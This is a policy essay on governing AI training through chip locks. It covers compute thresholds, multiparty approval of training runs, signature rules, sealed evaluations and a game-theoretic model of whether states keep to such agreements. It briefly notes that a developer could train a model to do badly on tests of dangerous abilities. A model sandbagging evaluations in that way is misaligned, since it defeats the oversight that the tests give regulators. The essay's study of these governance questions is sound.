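The strongest reason to doubt the proposal is that it relies on the size of a run, which may no longer be a good guide to danger. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. A chip lock set at 10^26 FLOP, the figure in California's law, would have let those runs start without approval.

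backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computation, and noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the most capable ones, and that what matters is how much computation the dangerous abilities require. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods could reproduce it with 10^26. If that guess is right, a threshold of 10^26 is only just low enough now and will probably be too high within a year.

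Hardware is getting cheaper too. Rahman cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that a dollar buys 1.37 times as much chip performance each year. Combined with the threefold gain from algorithms, this cuts the cost of a given result to about a quarter each year. At that rate, something that costs $500 million today would cost about $7 million in three years. In the RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) uses an economic model to show how more actors find a dangerous capability worth acquiring as costs fall. Controls can therefore weaken even if nobody changes the policy. Sytsma concludes that they delay the spread of such capabilities rather than contain it permanently.

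Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, the initial training in which it learns to predict text. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but Radar Digital gives their scores on Anthropic's internal index of ability as 130, 133 and 140. A count of total FLOP would include the later training if the log recorded all of it. The count would help less with distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger model's answers, because the small run benefits from the large one without repeating its computation. A developer can also compensate for a smaller training run by letting the finished model do more computation on each question, which a threshold for training doesn't cover.

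### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

The simplest response is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. The approvers could do this with a signed update to the ruleset, but the number of runs needing approval would grow quickly. If the threshold started at 10^26 in 2026 and fell threefold each year, it would reach about 1.5 × 10^22 by 2034, near the end of the changeover to locked chips. A hundred H100s could reach that threshold in less than five days, so approvers would be reviewing the work of university departments. Politicians are already arguing about much higher limits. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a proposed threshold of 10^25 would burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. Sacks puts the leading models at around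 10^27, which is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's disclosure unless the very largest models are well above the rest.

Rules could instead depend on what a model can do. A draft bill from Anthropic would block models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Such a rule is much more closely tied to the harms people fear. But approvers can't test a model before it exists, so they would have to let training begin and stop it if a test went badly. They would also need tests that reliably catch dangerous abilities, and people to interpret the results. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that includes risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators working inside AI companies.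 Anthropic would be subject to these rules. The evaluators could notice things that chips can't measure, but a company could ignore them unless a law or a technical lock gave them the power to stop a run.

Pretraining loss might be a compromise, since developers can forecast it before a run and measure it during one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss, and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, from which the Sonnet models' gains seem to have come. Kaplan also worries, according to Radar Digital, that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own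 safety problems. Companies also measure loss on different collections of text, so the approvers would have to agree on a standard one.

Finally, the approvers could concentrate on the largest runs of each year. The threshold would rise as the largest runs grew, and there would be few applications to review. This approach fits Sytsma's advice to use the time before models spread to build defences, and to control the other things a person needs to turn an AI capability into harm, which may stay scarce even after the models are widely available. The drawback is that society would have to live with each dangerous ability once it became cheap to develop, whether or not the defences were ready. A company with unusually good algorithms could also produce the most capable model of the year in a run too small to need approval.

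## Who signs, what they are shown and what happens when they disagree

Even if the chips can detect every run above a well-chosen threshold, people still have to decide which of those runs to allow. The engineering designs mostly do not specify who decides.

### Candidate approvers

Domestic approvers would be the easiest to appoint. A government could require approval from its AI regulator, a security agency and an outside auditor, all of whom could demand documents and question the developer's staff. But a government that wanted its own companies to get ahead could pressure both the regulator and the agency, and an auditor who depends on developers' fees has a reason to approve their runs. Foreign governments would therefore have little reason to trust the approvals.

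*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third flexHEG report, instead proposes giving keys to a few major states or groups of states. A small group can decide faster, and its members have enough bargaining power to make the others listen. Smaller states would have less reason to cooperate with a scheme they had no say in, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that these states form a bloc and share one key. The bloc would need its own voting rule, and a country outvoted within the bloc would have no further say.

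An international body could employ the technical staff that many governments lack. Belfield proposes one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would let either a national regulator or a treaty body issue the licences. If an international body were the only approver, however, states would continue their disagreements inside it. Belfield considers three voting rules for a related case, a joint AI project led by the United States: requiring consensus, giving each state one vote, or weighting votes by financial contribution. Belfield thinks all three risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted, and expects that the United States would keep the decision and only consult its allies. If the United States won't let its allies outvote it, it is unlikely to let a group that includes China do so.

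### What approvers would need to know

Belfield suggests that a developer might give a domestic regulator a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about the model's likely abilities, details of security and a plan for testing. Operators of nuclear power plants already write similar "safety cases". Approvers would also need the technical plan and enough information about the developer's previous model to judge whether the forecast of the new model's abilities is believable. An approver who sees only the total FLOP can compare it with a limit, but can't tell an unusually dangerous run from a routine one.

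These documents would be valuable to competitors. On a $500 million run, a method that saved a third of the computation would be worth over $160 million, and the developer would have to explain it to officials of several governments. States also have reasons to object. Petrie and colleagues warn that extensive openness could compromise national security and make the AI race worse by passing technology between rivals. If the United States and China were both approvers, for example, each would see the other's plans.

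A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a run stayed under 10^26 FLOP while keeping the code secret. But Ansari, citing Shavit, reports that such proofs are too inefficient for computations of this size. Shavit's alternative is for both sides to carry out the checks on a neutral cluster they trust.

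Sealed evaluations are closer to practical use, and the UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how such evaluations would work on chips with confidential computing. The developer encrypts its model and the approvers encrypt their test questions. Both sides inspect the program that will run the test, and the hardware lets only that program read the encrypted material. The program then releases a short signed result, such as "pass" or "fail". Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train a model to the test, and keeping the result short makes it harder to smuggle out the weights. However, Baker and colleagues expect current versions of the hardware to be hackable, which would worry a state with a valuable model to protect.

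Before a run starts, the approvers could test only the developer's previous model. They could then sign licences for the first month, test the partly trained model and decide whether to sign again. Expiring licences suit this approach well, though the first decision would still rest on a forecast of the new model's abilities. A developer might also train its model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. Even if the developer doesn't do this, a pass shows only that the model met the approvers' standard, so somebody has to know enough to set the right standard.

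### How many signatures

If all n approvers must sign, one refusal blocks a run. Under k-of-n approval, it takes n − k + 1 refusals. With a 3-of-5 rule, for example, two refusals still leave three willing signers, so blocking the run takes a third. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few.)

The table compares four rules for five approvers, using invented error rates. Each approver is unreachable 5% of the time. When reachable, each misjudges a run 16% of the time, the same rate as in the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse. The failures are independent, and the last two columns are calculated for the case where everyone is reachable.

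| Signatures needed | Refusals that block | Enough approvers reachable | Dangerous run approved | Safe run blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | over 99.9% | 58% | 0.01% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 99.9% | 3% | 3% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 97.7% | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 77% | 0.01% | 58% |

Unanimity almost never lets a dangerous run through, but it blocks more than half of the safe ones. It also requires every approver to be reachable. If each is reachable with probability 0.95, all five are reachable with probability 0.95^5, or 77%. Delays become more likely if they have to sign repeatedly. In the worked example, each chip needed five licences. If the approvers signed a batch each month, all five batches would be on time with probability 28% under unanimity, against 99.4% if three of the five approvals were enough.

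Real approvers would probably catch fewer dangerous runs than the table suggests, because they would read the same filing and rely on many of the same tests. 3-of-5 still looks like a better starting point than unanimity, though a government that considered allowing one bad run far worse than blocking many good ones might reasonably prefer 4-of-5.

A major state, however, would have a strong incentive to demand a veto, either as an approver who must always sign or through enough votes to block a decision alone. Aarne and Petrie point out that a majority could gang up on one country, for instance by restricting a type of chip that mainly that country uses. In the UN Security Council, a substantive resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. A similar rule for training runs would please powerful states, but their vetoes would bring back much of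 the fragility of unanimity.

If a licence needs a signature from only one of the approving governments, a run can be blocked only if all of them refuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest this rule for general operating licences, so that no single government could switch off another country's chips. It would be a poor rule for dangerous runs, because developers would apply to the most permissive approver. A combined system could require one signature for ordinary use of a chip and several for a very large run.

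### When the approvers disagree

Aarne and Petrie set out fairly detailed rules for deadlock over changes to a ruleset, but not over single runs. In their basic scheme, every approver must sign a new ruleset, and each ruleset expires after a period such as three months. If the approvers can't agree on a replacement in time, every device locks. An approver could therefore refuse to sign until the others made concessions. Worse, a state that had secretly found a way round the lock could refuse to sign and leave its rivals' chips useless. To prevent this, the scheme could let a majority of approvers extend the current ruleset.

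Extensions create a new way to cheat. If all the approvers sign a stricter ruleset after an accident, a few of them could still secretly sign an extension of the old one and use it in a hidden data centre, where the chips could not detect that a newer ruleset existed. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder but brings back the hostage problem. Under a 2-of-3 rule, any two approvers can refuse an extension and make demands of the third.

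Chips could also report which ruleset they are running, although a state could claim that some of its chips had gone missing in transit. Another remedy is to keep each approver's key inside a flexHEG device that numbers every signature and does not sign conflicting rulesets. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

If the parties can't settle a disagreement any other way, devices could fall back on the baseline ruleset, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a "bill of rights". Under it, small clusters with slow outside connections could run anything, and any job the authorities had once approved as safe could stay permitted permanently. States might then find it easier to accept a rule that lets others outvote them. But a major state would probably still refuse to let others shut it out of advanced AI research indefinitely, and permanent approval is risky because people may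 discover a model's dangers long after its release.

Approving single training runs requires fewer of these provisions. If the approvers disagree about a run, that run doesn't start, but other chips keep working, so the world's data centres don't need an emergency extension to stay in operation. The compute threshold already serves much of the baseline ruleset's purpose, since runs below it need no signatures.

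A unanimity requirement lets the least cautious approver block a new restriction, but it lets the most cautious approver block a training run. A state might therefore accept unanimity for rules and find it intolerable for runs.

Renewals are harder, because approvers who refuse to sign next month's licences stop a run that is partway through. At the cloud price of $5.60 an hour, 100,000 chips cost about $13 million a day. The developer could save the weights and use the chips for smaller jobs during the dispute, so the loss might be much lower. One compromise would require four of five signatures to start a run and three to continue it. At least two approvers would then have to change their minds to halt the run, which protects the developer but makes it harder to act on a worrying test result.

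Under a 3-of-5 rule, three approvers could still authorize a run without telling the other two. Numbering the signatures would help if approvers had to show one another the complete sequence.

### Vetoes, extortion and abuse

If the parties mistakenly refused a training run, most of the lost benefits would go unnoticed because the model would never exist. This is a serious objection to requiring unanimous approval, and a milder one to requiring permission at all.

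Aarne and Petrie also present the case for embracing the veto. If advanced AI could threaten everyone's survival, perhaps nobody should develop it without the consent of all the major parties affected. They think this would be easier to accept if the veto covered chips for research but not chips running finished models, so that existing services could continue. They don't expect states to use the veto often. Its main purpose would be to give countries that are falling behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share technology.

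The leader might call that extortion, sometimes correctly. A chip responds the same way whether an approver withholds a signature over a failed safety test or over a trade dispute. Letting enough other approvers override a refusal is a better protection than having approvers publish their reasons, because a government can easily present a commercial grievance as a safety concern. However, allowing overrides means giving up the universal veto.

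Several governments can also abuse their power together, for example by refusing every newcomer that might compete with their own companies. Aarne and Petrie would limit the system to real threats to international security, write protections into national law and keep the locks out of personal devices. Baker and colleagues describe a weaker arrangement in which each country would issue its own licences from a small, known set of chips, and the other side would monitor all communication with those chips. This may be easier to negotiate, but it isn't multiparty authorization, because the other side would learn about a licence without being able to refuse it.

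Attackers would target the approval system itself. Requiring all five approvers to sign, rather than any three, makes permission harder to forge because a thief needs all five keys. It also makes new runs easier to block, since an attacker who wanted to freeze the development of advanced AI would need to disable only the least protected approver instead of three.

Sovereignty may be the hardest objection to answer. Ansari expects many states to reject any authority that can remotely disable their chips, and says that nobody has worked out in detail how to spread this power across jurisdictions. Aarne and Petrie reply that governments would adopt such a scheme only if they believed AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that they would then impose some kind of control anyway. A shared system could be more open and less intrusive than controls imposed by one country. This is a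 fair answer to a state that already depends on American permission to import chips, but it is less persuasive to one that can make its own.

Each state would also have to trust that the lock contained no backdoor. For two rival blocs, Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each device with two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they took apart one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

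### Would states stay in?

A state could join and cheat later. Aarne and Petrie examine the temptation with a simple model of two rival blocs. They set the value of a working agreement at 1 for each side. If one side secretly breaks the agreement, a race begins, and three quantities determine whether cheating was worthwhile:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement.
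- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the side that cheated first wins, provided there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as zero. The cheater avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − P(doom), then wins with probability P(W|D) and gains U(W). Multiplying these gives the expected value of cheating, so staying in is better when

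U(W) · (1 − P(doom)) · P(W|D) < 1.

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Multiplying 1.5 by the 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.35, so the agreement holds if the first cheater's chance of winning is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or 0.74. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 1 ÷ 1.8, or 0.56. Two evenly matched sides would each start with a chance of 0.5, so in the second case a small head start would make cheating attractive.

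Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 and 10% reasonable. They base the second figure partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. If the risk is high enough, cheating doesn't pay even for a side that is certain to win. This happens when P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), which is 33% in the first case and 50% in the second. (Aarne and Petrie print the condition as 1/U(W), apparently by mistake.)

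The same calculation suggests that a leader with an 80% chance of winning a race would refuse to join, because the race would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader. That would change only if the other side offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08 to the leader, or if the leader believed that the chance of catastrophe was at least 17%.

Aarne and Petrie think enforced rules are probably less stable than an agreement that relies on verification alone. Under verification alone, a country that catches its rival cheating can respond at once, because its own chips have no lock. Under enforced rules, its chips stay locked until it also finds a way round the lock or gets the required signatures, possibly including the cheater's. A hidden bypass therefore gives the cheater a longer head start, which raises P(W|D). This weakness is especially serious in multiparty authorization,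 because a state with a bypass could train in secret while vetoing its rivals' runs.

Enforced rules have an advantage if the only way around them is to tamper with chips one at a time, because cheating would then be slow and neither side could abandon the agreement overnight. That advantage depends on nobody finding a software flaw that unlocks thousands of chips at once, and such a flaw is hard to rule out in advance.

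The model's weakest assumption is probably that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, since most governments would surely prefer to lose. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of zero, the limit in the first case would drop from 0.74 to about 0.68. The model also assumes that a working agreement removes all the major risks, and it treats cheating as all or nothing. Real disputes would start with a refused inspection or some missing chips, and a government might have to respond before it knew whether anyone had cheated. Aarne and Petrie expect their general conclusions to hold in a more realistic model. That seems plausible for the direction of each effect, but the figures of 0.74 and 0.56 are only illustrations.

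### Where governments stood in autumn 2026

The United States and China had started talking about AI, though not on these terms. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. During Xi's visit to the United States that month, the two governments announced further talks on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still used "AI".

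In November, after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

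Exchanging views and reporting incidents involve much less than approving each other's training runs. The detailed proposals for joint approval come from researchers. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned some of that work, the flexHEG reports, but this does not commit the British government to joint approval.
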